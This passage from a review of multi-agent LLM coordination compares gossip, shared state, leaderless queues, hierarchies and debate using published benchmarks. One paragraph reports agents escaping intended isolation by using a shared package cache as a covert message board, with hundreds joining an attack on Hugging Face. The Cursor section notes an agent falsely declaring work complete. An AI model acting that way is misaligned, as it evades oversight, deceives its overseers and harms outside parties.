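
Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H, so both prefer G. The team finishes in 8 steps if robot 1 gets G, because robot 2 must then walk to H, but in only 5 if robot 2 gets G. Both agents should therefore name robot 2, even though robot 1 is closer to G. Disagreeing is worse than either agreement, because it counts as 10 steps if each agent names its own robot and 11 if each names the other's.

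Across 8,511 conflicts, agents using five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time. The rate was 99.0% for Gemma 4 12B and 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most conflicts involved two robots, whose agents would agree half the time if they chose at random. If the agents disagreed, they tried once more, and a random draw settled any remaining conflict.

With every model, reaching agreement also helped the teams finish sooner on average than they did under a rule that always gave the goal to the lowest-numbered robot. Gemma 4 12B teams took 13.78 steps, compared with 14.06 under the rule and 13.17 with the best possible assignment. A central program with the same map could have computed that assignment directly, so the method is mainly of interest where communication is scarce or unreliable.

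The conditions favoured coordination, because all the agents in a team used the same model, had nearly identical prompts and knew that the others were copies. They agreed partly because they were running the same computation on similar inputs. Teams of different models may do much worse. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, cite experiments by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with one another.

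### Gossip

Fixed neighbours are a weakness when agents come and go. In a gossip protocol, each agent regularly exchanges what it knows with a few randomly chosen peers. In Habiba and Khan's example, agent 1 tells agents 2 and 3 about a discovery in the first round, and they tell agent 4 in the second. If every informed agent told one new agent per round, the number informed would double each round, and ten rounds would be enough to reach 1,000 agents. Real gossip is slower because agents often contact peers who already know, but this repetition helps news keep spreading when some agents have failed.

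Each item has a version number or timestamp, and when two agents have different versions, both keep the newer one. If an agent sends no messages for a set number of rounds, its peers mark it as possibly failed and spread that information too, so no central monitor is needed.

The drawback is that some agents always have old information. An agent may start a task before hearing that another has already claimed it. False reports also spread as easily as true ones. Digital signatures can show who sent a report but not whether it is right, so an agent may have to wait until several peers confirm it. Habiba and Khan advise against relying on gossip where events must follow a strict order, as with payments, or where all agents need the same information at the same moment.

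They offer a research agenda but no experiments, so the case for gossip among language-model agents still rests on its record in older computer networks. They and *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) both propose gossip as a supplement to structured messages, for spreading information such as how busy each agent is and which tasks are available.

### Coordination through shared state

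Agents can also coordinate without sending messages, through traces they leave in their environment, which biologists call stigmergy. An ant returning with food leaves a scent trail, and other ants follow and strengthen it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code repositories as an equivalent for language-model agents, because one agent can read and extend what another has added.

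Abrahamsson and colleagues showed that this can happen even when agents do not know about each other. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for intermediate results, which each agent's prompt presented as its own. Two of the agents needed each other's result. In one run, the first agent could add up the digits of 861298 to get 34, and the second could add up the digits of 659838 to get 39, but both had to report the product of the two sums. Each saved its own sum, checked the store again, found an entry with the name of the missing sum, and answered 1,326.

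Both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. They never succeeded when each agent had a private store. Success also depended on an instruction in the prompt to check the workspace again before submitting. Without it, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in only 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50.

Shared storage can become an unplanned communication channel. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident involving agents in test environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents found that they shared a cache of software packages and used it as a message board. The evaluation group METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

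A deliberate design needs rules for who does what and how to correct mistakes. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) keeps a main agent that is responsible for the whole task. It posts requests on a shared "blackboard", and the other agents decide for themselves whether to respond. DeLM, the system by Mao and colleagues, has no main agent:

1. The first agent to start reserves part of the work and lists other parts in a shared queue. After that, any agent can add tasks.
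2. Each agent claims one task at a time. The first claim wins, and everyone can see who is working on what.
3. Agents add short entries to a shared log when they have a usable result or find that an approach fails. They can attach files for others to copy.
4. Nobody can edit an earlier entry. An agent that finds a mistake adds a new entry about it, and the correction follows as another entry or a repair task.
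5. Each agent reads the log before it submits its own complete solution.

In the workshop example, a travel agent that noticed the wrong date could record in a new entry that the room confirmation was for 6 April, and the catering agent would read it before ordering lunch.

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents configure and repair software through a command line. With GPT-6 Astra, two DeLM agents solved 85.0%, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex solved 71.7% with or without subagents. With Claude Opus 5.5, two DeLM agents solved 93.3%, compared with 81.7% for Claude Code alone and 80.0% with subagents, and the average time fell from 131 minutes to 65. The GPT-6 Astra pair cost $13.65 per task, more than Codex alone ($9.01) but less than Codex with subagents ($25.80).

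This is the best recent evidence for coordination without a central agent, because the competing systems used the same models and were commercial products. The researchers tested only long tasks, because they expected coordination to matter there. Going from two agents to four made DeLM faster but lowered its accuracy by 3–4 points. With four agents, each built less of its own solution, so the parts were more likely not to fit together, and one faulty part could spoil several solutions. Success also depends on the details of the design. Removing any one of the coordination mechanisms made two agents about as slow as one. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, tried a flat design and abandoned it.

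### Self-chosen roles against a coordinator

Dochkina ran a direct comparison between self-organisation and central control in March 2026, as part of a set of experiments with more than 20,000 task runs. It covered four protocols:

| Protocol | How the agents settle their roles | Pilot score | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
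| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order; each reads the finished work of those before it and picks a role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All announce the roles they intend to take, then all decide at once | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | All see the roles taken in past tasks and decide at once | 0.503 | not reported |

The pilot used eight GPT-4.1-mini agents. The larger test used 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a change to a company's security system. The sequential protocol also beat the coordinator with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 to 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 to 0.713).

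A language model rated each solution, giving it one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The score is the total divided by 16, so 0.875 is 14 points and 0.767 is a little over 12. No people checked these ratings, and Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may rate longer answers higher. The tasks were also artificial. The sequential protocol's lead is consistent enough to take seriously, but it is based on one model's ratings and may not carry over to tasks with a definite right answer.

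The winning protocol may not count as peer-to-peer. Its agents choose their own roles and none gives orders, but the designer fixes the sequence in which they act, and information flows only one way, so the first agent can never respond to the last. Dochkina calls the protocol a hybrid. The protocol also brings back waiting, because 16 agents must work one after another, whereas a coordinator's workers can all start once they have the plan.

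The comparison also changes both how agents get their roles and what they can read. Sequential agents choose their own roles and can read finished work, whereas the coordinator assigns roles to agents that work in parallel and have no finished work to read. Dochkina attributes the protocol's success to the finished work. Comparing the protocol with a coordinator that assigns roles and then has the agents work in turn would show how much self-chosen roles add.

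The fully autonomous Shared protocol came last, but it is also a poor test of peer-to-peer exchange. Its agents could not see what the others were doing on the current task, so they often duplicated roles. Broadcast is the closest to an exchange between equals. It scored well below the coordinator, but its agents exchanged intentions only once.

In one test from the same study, only the stronger model did better when agents chose their own roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Groups of 32 agents recovered their quality within one iteration after losing an agent, even a well-connected one, which supports the claim about single points of failure. On the simplest tasks, quality neither fell nor rose as groups grew from 64 to 256 agents, and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups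 chose to do nothing.

### Sharing information without combining it

Information sometimes has to be split among agents, for example when there is too much for one model to read. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can then work out an answer together. The data for each of 30 computing problems was divided equally among 2 to 100 agents, and every agent had to submit the correct overall answer. The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and decided for themselves what to send and when. The 1,620 experiments covered three open models.

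The average success rate was 36.9% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. To separate the difficulty of coordination from that of the problems, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B on the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, and the hardest, such as sorting the whole data set:

| Number of agents | Easiest: one agent with all data | Easiest: team | Hardest: one agent with all data | Hardest: team |
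|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent also struggled with the largest problems. The team still did worse than the single agent on these problems, even though dividing the work ought to help most there.

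Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were good at communicating but bad at combining what they had learned. Some failures fit this description, such as a run in which an agent had all the data it needed but submitted 619 instead of 620. But such calculation errors occurred in only 28.6% of the classified runs. In 37.2%, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others, for example after contacting 28 out of 100. In 29.9%, the agents submitted different answers. A run could have more than one of these problems. Many agents therefore failed to recognise that they needed more information. A rule against submitting early could partly fix this.

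Shared files gave DeepSeek its lowest success rate, 31.5%, compared with 38.9% for direct messages and 40.4% for broadcasts. DeLM got better results with shared state, but it used much newer models and different tasks. Its agents also had a queue of claimed tasks and a log of failures, whereas the DeepSeek agents had only a plain set of files. Liu and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, and they ran each configuration only once.

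The agents sometimes created a coordinator without being told to. When 20 DeepSeek agents had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to agent 0, which is close to the most efficient solution. On the hardest problems, groups with such a leader did worse than groups without one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data the leader had to process.

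## Central coordination: one agent that plans and assigns the work

The DeepSeek agents that sent their results to agent 0 had arrived at central coordination, the design most developers start with. Its supporters argue that one agent has to be responsible for the whole task, because agents that each handle only one part may leave the hardest or least attractive work undone.

### The case for a single owner

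A worker with one bounded job needs only the material for that job, while the coordinator keeps track of the overall goal. Anthropic gives code review as an example. One agent looks for security holes, a second checks that tests cover the new code, a third checks the code's style, and a fourth checks that the code fits the rest of the program. The jobs overlap little, so the coordinator can assign all four at once and merge the findings into one review.

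A coordinator can also check each result before other agents build on it. In the workshop example, a coordinator that required every confirmation to be for 4 June would reject the room booking before the travel agent bought any tickets. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes such a design for a bank that processes loan applications. A planning component assigns data extraction and credit scoring to different agents, and a quality component checks their outputs against set formats before adding them to the shared record. The system also logs what each agent did, which should make failures easier to audit. The paper argues for this design but reports no measurements of how well it works.

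*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for central coordination. It simulated groups of people sharing resources such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. When agents shared a budget, appointing a team leader and stating priorities clearly improved the results. Stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages was a simpler remedy for failed food orders. The main comparison supports having one decision-maker more than having one agent manage others, since an agent that serves everyone has no other agents to manage. It also assumes that people are willing to share an agent, which a buyer and a seller may not be.

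The main weakness of central coordination, as Mao and colleagues noted of Claude Code, is that one agent's discoveries reach the others only through the coordinator. If the security reviewer finds a flaw in the login system that affects the fourth agent's work, the coordinator has to notice that it does and tell that agent. A central planner may also assign work badly, although the central router that Fradkin and Krishnan tested solved about as many tasks as their market did.

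### Cursor's experiment with equal agents

The best-known practical argument for hierarchy comes from Cursor's abandoned flat design. Two posts by Lin from early 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and, at more length, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describe how the company tried to build a web browser from scratch with large groups of agents. A single agent had failed because it lost track of the work and kept announcing success too early. Cursor wanted to know whether ten times as much computing power could produce ten times as much useful work.

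Its first multi-agent design had no leader. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that two agents wouldn't claim the same one. The lock was meant to keep the others from changing the file until the agent released it. But agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, tried to take locks they already held, and sometimes changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three and spent most of their time waiting.

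Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and the project could go long periods without progress.

The trouble with locks is weak evidence that agents need a leader, because ordinary database software can handle many simultaneous claims. Agents in DeLM, the leaderless system by Mao and colleagues, claimed tasks from a queue without this problem, though only in groups of two to four. The avoidance of hard tasks is better evidence for hierarchy, because a queue shows which tasks are unclaimed but gives no agent a reason to take them.

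### Planners, workers and two bottlenecks

Cursor went through three more designs before it settled on one.

| Design | How it worked | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Agents claimed tasks through a shared file | Waiting, confusion and avoidance of hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | A planner wrote the whole plan, an executor assigned the tasks, and a judge decided whether to run another round | The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan could not adapt until the next |
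| Continuous executor | One agent planned and managed the work without waiting for rounds to end | The executor had too many jobs |
| Recursive planners and workers | Planners divided the project among subplanners, and isolated workers carried out the tasks | Some conflicting edits and a steady number of small errors |

The continuous executor had to plan, do research, create tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results, and decide when the project was done. It began to pause at random, stop other agents, do the work itself, and declare the project complete before it was finished. Lin concludes that it had too many roles and objectives at once.

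In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. If part of the project is large enough to divide further, the planner creates a subplanner for that part, and the subplanner can do the same. Each worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other agents until it finishes. It then sends a single report to the planner that asked for the work. The report covers what the worker did, what it found, where it departed from the plan and any remaining concerns, so the planner can revise its plans as reports arrive.

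Adding layers of planners lets a system direct more workers, but details can get lost as they pass between layers. Suppose a planner can keep up with ten reports at a time. Alone, it can direct ten workers. Ten subplanners raise this to 100 workers, and one more layer raises it to 1,000, with 111 planners in all. But a discovery in one branch may then need six handoffs to reach a worker in another, three up to the root planner and three down. If each handoff keeps the important detail 90% of the time, the detail arrives only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. Agents can recover some of the lost detail by reading the shared code.

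Cursor also removed a second central role, the integrator, which checked the quality of all finished work and merged it into the main version of the code. Hundreds of workers had been queuing for this one agent. Without it, they resolved conflicts themselves. The system still centralised the goal and the division of work, but not the final merging. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle".

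Strict checking caused a similar jam. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct before a worker could submit it, a single typo could stall the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor then accepted a small, steady number of errors, and it recommends a final repair pass before release. This weakens the argument that a coordinator provides one place to check everything, at least in projects with hundreds of workers.

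The agents wrote more than a million lines of browser code in about a week. At its peak, the system made around 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) per hour, and over one week the agents used their tools 10 million times. These figures measure activity more than quality. Cursor expected the code to be imperfect and did not intend the browser for outside use.

The two posts describe engineering experience, and we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement came from hierarchy. Nobody ran the flat and hierarchical designs with the same models, instructions and budget. Cursor changed its models, prompts and project instructions along the way, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than either the models or the software around them.

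### Four chains of command in a simulated factory

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, held the task constant and changed only the rules for who decides. Their benchmark, DESBench, simulates a factory with five areas and twelve work cells. Jobs arrive, machines break down, and all the work draws on shared limits such as an energy budget. An early decision can therefore cause a shortage much later. The researchers compared four protocols:

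- *Centralised.* The plant agent sends each piece of work directly to a cell, which has to accept it.
- *Hierarchical.* The plant agent chooses an area, the area's agent chooses a cell, and the cell has to accept. Failures go back up the chain.
- *Heterarchical.* Cells bid for work and can refuse it, in a version of the contract net with a mediator.
- *Holonic.* Cells can refuse work, and an area tries its other cells before it passes the problem up to the plant.

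All four keep the plant agent, so the benchmark compares degrees of central authority and does not include free exchange between equals. These are averages over six combinations of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.5) and two software frameworks:

| Protocol | Jobs finished, of 10 | Simulated time at the end | Total lateness of finished jobs | Breaches of limits | Messages | Runs cut short |
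|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 9.8 | 76 | 250 | 32 | 118 | 3% |
| Hierarchical | 8.9 | 62 | 141 | 52 | 112 | 19% |
| Heterarchical | 9.5 | 64 | 148 | 55 | 319 | 9% |
| Holonic | 5.2 | 38 | 68 | 24 | 93 | 68% |

The holonic protocol looks fastest only because many of its runs stopped early. Timing ends when a run stalls, and the lateness in the table excludes jobs that never finish. This also makes the hierarchical protocol look slightly better than it is, but it does not explain the whole gain over centralised control. With Gemini-3-Flash, the hierarchical protocol finished 9.7 jobs compared with 10 under centralised control, while the time fell from 75 to 62 and lateness from 248 to 144. With Qwen-3.5, it left more than two jobs in ten unfinished. Hierarchy therefore helped most when the model could keep work moving through both levels.

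Even then, the factory broke its limits more often under the hierarchical protocol. With Gemini-3-Flash, it recorded about 55 breaches, compared with 33 under the centralised protocol. Wang and colleagues attribute the breaches to poor alignment between levels. The extra breaches might be acceptable in a factory with tight deadlines, but one with a strict energy budget would do better with a single plant agent. But centralised control deteriorated markedly as the environment became more complex, and Wang and colleagues consider hierarchy a balanced choice for moderate complexity.

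Bidding could match the speed of a hierarchy without leaving work unfinished, but it took far more messages. In one framework, GPT-5.4 finished all ten jobs in 64 units of time under the heterarchical protocol, which uses bidding, and 9.8 jobs in 78 units under centralised control. Bidding took 471 messages, compared with 118 for centralised control.

### How laboratories arrange larger teams

By autumn 2026, laboratories were running teams that combined a lead agent with shared state. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The proof took 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

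*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts at the project failed because agents lost track of its state. Anthropic solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. A researcher directed the project, but the agents relied on the graph to keep track of it.

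In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. One agent was the lead, prompted to split up the problem and assign the parts. The other 999 were helpers, prompted to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a database built to handle many simultaneous changes. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens as the original run, and their proof was a seventh as long.

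Martin calls this a toy experiment, and it had several advantages over the first run. The agents started with 47 proved results from the earlier proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. The work was also easy to divide, and Lean could check whether each proof was valid, so the lead did not have to. Anthropic did not report a run without a lead, so the lead's contribution beyond what the database provided is unknown.

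Claude Code's agent teams offer a similar mixture on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic, a lead assigns tasks and combines the results, but teammates can message one another directly. The main weakness of the code-review design was that every discovery had to go through the lead, and direct messages avoid this.

Naming a leader is not enough by itself to make agents coordinate well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had a chief executive who assigned all the work, some had prescribed types of team, and others were told only to form teams. The results differed little between these setups, and all of them produced bad games. Because they all failed, the experiment can't show much about which structure is best.

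The model made a larger difference. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 sets of code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by not editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files and still merged most of their changes. Cursor's flat design used models that predate this improvement, so newer agents might need less supervision.

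Fixed assignments can also narrow a search. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents looked for software vulnerabilities and coordinated through a forum, while a separate agent ruled on their findings. The group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents with assigned search areas found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's discoveries lay outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per discovery, so the group's advantage came largely from being free to search elsewhere. The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common.

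The order of work can matter as much as who is in charge. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 hard problems from recent mathematics research. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased system solved 78%. The phased system explored different ideas and then had a team check each promising answer, which kept the agents from settling too early on one line of reasoning. In a separate test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as several teams. The better arrangement scored up to 13 percentage points higher than the other, but which one was better depended on the task.

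## Which style performs best when conditions are equal

A group of ten agents may beat a single agent because it coordinates well, or because it has a better model, an extra search tool, more documents or ten times the computation. To isolate the effect of coordination, researchers have to give every design the same model, tools and information. They also have to decide how to treat computation, since some designs naturally use more of it. They can give every design the same amount and see which performs best, or let each use what it needs and record both the amount and the quality of the results. Both comparisons are fair, but they can rank the designs differently.

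### When extra information looks like better coordination

Information is the hardest of these conditions to hold fixed. For example, a peer-to-peer group might book a workshop for the right date more often than a centrally coordinated team simply because its travel agent had an invitation with the date written as "4 June". The coordinator might have had only "04/06", which could also mean 6 April.

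Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, give this problem a mathematical form. Let *Y* be the right answer, *A* the answer the agents finally give, and *E* all the evidence that enters the system from outside, including the request, documents and tool results. A loss function ℓ(*A*, *Y*) sets the cost of each kind of mistake, and *V*(*E*) is the lowest average loss that any decision rule could achieve with that evidence. Then, however the agents divide the work and pass on their messages,

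average ℓ(*A*, *Y*) ≥ *V*(*E*).

The agents' messages contain no information about the right answer beyond what is in the evidence. An ideal decision-maker with all the evidence could therefore simulate the whole team and do at least as well. Adding an agent that rereads the same material cannot lower this decision-maker's expected error, but adding one that runs a test or looks up a new fact can.

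Ao and colleagues conclude that when two designs differ in their tools, documents or transcript length, a better score for one does not show that it coordinates better. They recommend giving every design the same outside evidence and the same capacity to pass information to the final decision. The second condition is debatable, because getting findings to the agent that needs them is much of the purpose of coordination. For example, the shared log in DeLM, the leaderless coding system, is part of its design, so giving rival systems the same log would remove much of the difference the comparison is meant to measure.

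The experiments show how large the effects of information can be. In them, GPT-4.1 mini answered 200 four-choice exam questions from MMLU.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Chain of two agents | 41.2% |
| Chain of three agents | 43.5% |
| Chain of five agents | 22.5% |
| One agent with Wikipedia | 87.2% |
| Two agents with Wikipedia, and a third to combine their reports | 89.8% |
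| The same, but one of the two searches academic papers instead | 89.8% |

Only the first agent in each chain saw the question. In the three-agent version, it was told to analyse the question without answering it, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Few real systems hide the task from the agent that has to answer it, so handoffs usually do less harm than these results suggest. The message format also mattered. On a subset of 50 questions, a three-agent chain scored 58.1% when the agents passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each answer.

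Wikipedia did not help, probably because the model's training had already covered most of the relevant facts. On another set of questions, about 200 fictional entities, a lookup tool raised a single agent's accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. If a study gave that tool only to a team, the 58-point gain would appear to come from working together.

### Long contexts and handoffs

The limit applies to a decision-maker that uses all its evidence perfectly. Real models often make more mistakes as their context fills up, which gives a team an advantage that the theorem leaves out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this advantage against the detail that agents lose when they hand over work.

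In their model, a task is a series of steps that must all succeed. If a step fails with probability ε(*c*) when the context holds *c* tokens, its cost is

*g*(*c*) = −ln(1 − ε(*c*)).

The chance of completing the task is *e* raised to minus the sum of these penalties. Splitting the task shortens each agent's context but adds a penalty *h* for every handoff.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff summary takes 300. They assume that *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*, so the agent fails on about 1% of attempts at the first transaction and 19% at the hundredth. For a single agent with 20 transactions, the values of *g* add up to 0.56, so it succeeds *e*^−0.56 ≈ 57% of the time. For four agents that handle five transactions each, they add up to only 0.28, and three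 handoffs at 0.02 each raise the total to 0.34, for a success rate of 71%. If each handoff added 0.2 instead, the team would succeed only 41% of the time. If a longer context did no harm, handoffs would only lower the success rate, in line with the theorem.

They then tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how one language model's accuracy declined and how much it lost in handoffs, and used these measurements to predict that splitting the work would improve results beyond about ten transactions. Five-step agents beat a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They did not test ledgers of fewer than ten transactions, where they predicted the single agent would do better.

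The benefit here comes from starting with a fresh context, which a single agent could also do by summarising its notes and clearing its context. A fair test of teamwork should therefore let the single agent do this.

### Centralised teams and debate on six benchmarks

The broadest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the designs used the same task prompts and tools, with a matched reasoning budget that averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. There were five designs:

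- *Single agent.* One agent does everything.
- *Independent.* Agents work separately, and their outputs are joined together without comparison or a vote.
- *Centralised.* A coordinator divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
- *Decentralised.* Every agent exchanges arguments with every other over several rounds, and the group then settles on an answer.
- *Hybrid.* A coordinator is in charge, but the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

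The study's "decentralised" design is all-to-all debate, so it does not test peer-to-peer exchange in which agents claim separate tasks from a queue or build on one another's work through shared files. Its independent design has no step that picks the most common answer, which makes it weaker than the independent vote that often beats debate.

These are the average success rates for five of the six benchmarks, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets:

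| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, the centralised team scored 27.8% and the single agent scored 34.4%. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, working in a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

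The type of task mattered far more than the choice between a coordinator and debate. Both designs gained at least 26 percentage points in finance and lost at least 23 in planning, but they never differed by more than about five points on any task in the table. Many of these differences could be due to chance. Each combination of model and design attempted 50 to 100 tasks on four of the benchmarks, but only 20 on the software and command-line ones, where the margin of error for a single combination was about 20 points either way.

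Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and planning to how easily the work divides. In finance, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. In the Minecraft planning task, a single agent could craft a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary.

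Teams also needed more turns than a single agent, which averaged 7.2 in the study. Independent agents averaged 11.4 turns (58% more), debate 26.1 (263% more), the centralised team 27.7 (285% more) and the hybrid 44.3 (515% more).

The budgets may not have been fully equal. The single agent, the centralised team and the debaters had similar average success rates (46.6%, 46.3% and 47.7%), so their success per token should also have been similar if they used the same number of tokens. But success per 1,000 tokens was 67.7 for the single agent, 21.5 for the centralised team and 23.9 for debate. The teams therefore seem to have used about three times as many tokens in total as the single agent, perhaps because the matched budget left out some of the text they exchanged. If so, the comparison favours the teams, and their losses would be larger under a strictly equal budget.

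### Whether strong agents outgrow teamwork

The study also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A good single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The negative effect of a strong single-agent score is among the study's better-supported findings, and the 45% rule was correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work.

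However, 45% is unlikely to be a fixed threshold. Debate improved on the single agent in office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%. In DeLM, a newer system, pairs of agents beat single agents by more than ten points on long command-line tasks, even though the single agents already solved over 70% of them. The threshold probably depends on how much of the remaining difficulty additional agents can remove, which is greater for tasks that take hours than for a three-step recipe.

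Kim and colleagues also fitted a 20-parameter formula that predicts performance from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice, but those combinations came from benchmarks used to fit the formula. It predicted success rates on a new benchmark much less reliably, and with only six benchmarks, most of the proposed effects lost statistical significance under a stricter test. Developers can use the study to decide which designs to try, but they still need to test those designs on their own tasks.

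### What "17 times the errors" means

The study reports an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams. The 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1/0.534 ≈ 1.9 times as often.

The study uses two measures with similar names. Task-level amplification compares failure rates:

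(1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time, a failure rate of 0.630, so their figure is 0.630/0.534 ≈ 1.18. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 comes from trace-level amplification, which uses the tokens in each trace to estimate how much extra work arises when coordination fails. One wrong number can mislead several agents and waste hundreds of steps but still cause only one task to fail.

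The trace-level figure is hard to interpret for independent agents, because they never communicate and the study's error classification shows no coordination failures for them. Kim and colleagues attribute their figure of 17.2 to mistakes that pass unchecked into the combined output. The study also uses one value for each design across all six benchmarks, and the figure did not significantly predict performance by itself once the formula included the other measures.

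The rates of particular errors give more direct evidence that checking helps. Agents left out information they had already established in 8.3% of centralised cases and 11.2% of debates, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Designs with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more than a single agent. A coordinator therefore seems to catch mistakes, but the benefit is much smaller than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 suggests.

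### Five designs on 100 forecasting questions

In a May 2026 study, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov took the other approach to computation and let the total cost vary. They gave all five designs the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, prompt template and reply length limit. The questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, and were settled after the model's training data ended. Web search was off, so no design could find newer information than another.

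The study scores forecasts with the Brier score, which Fradkin and Krishnan also used. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Two forecasters can earn the same score in different ways, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split the average into three parts:

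Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

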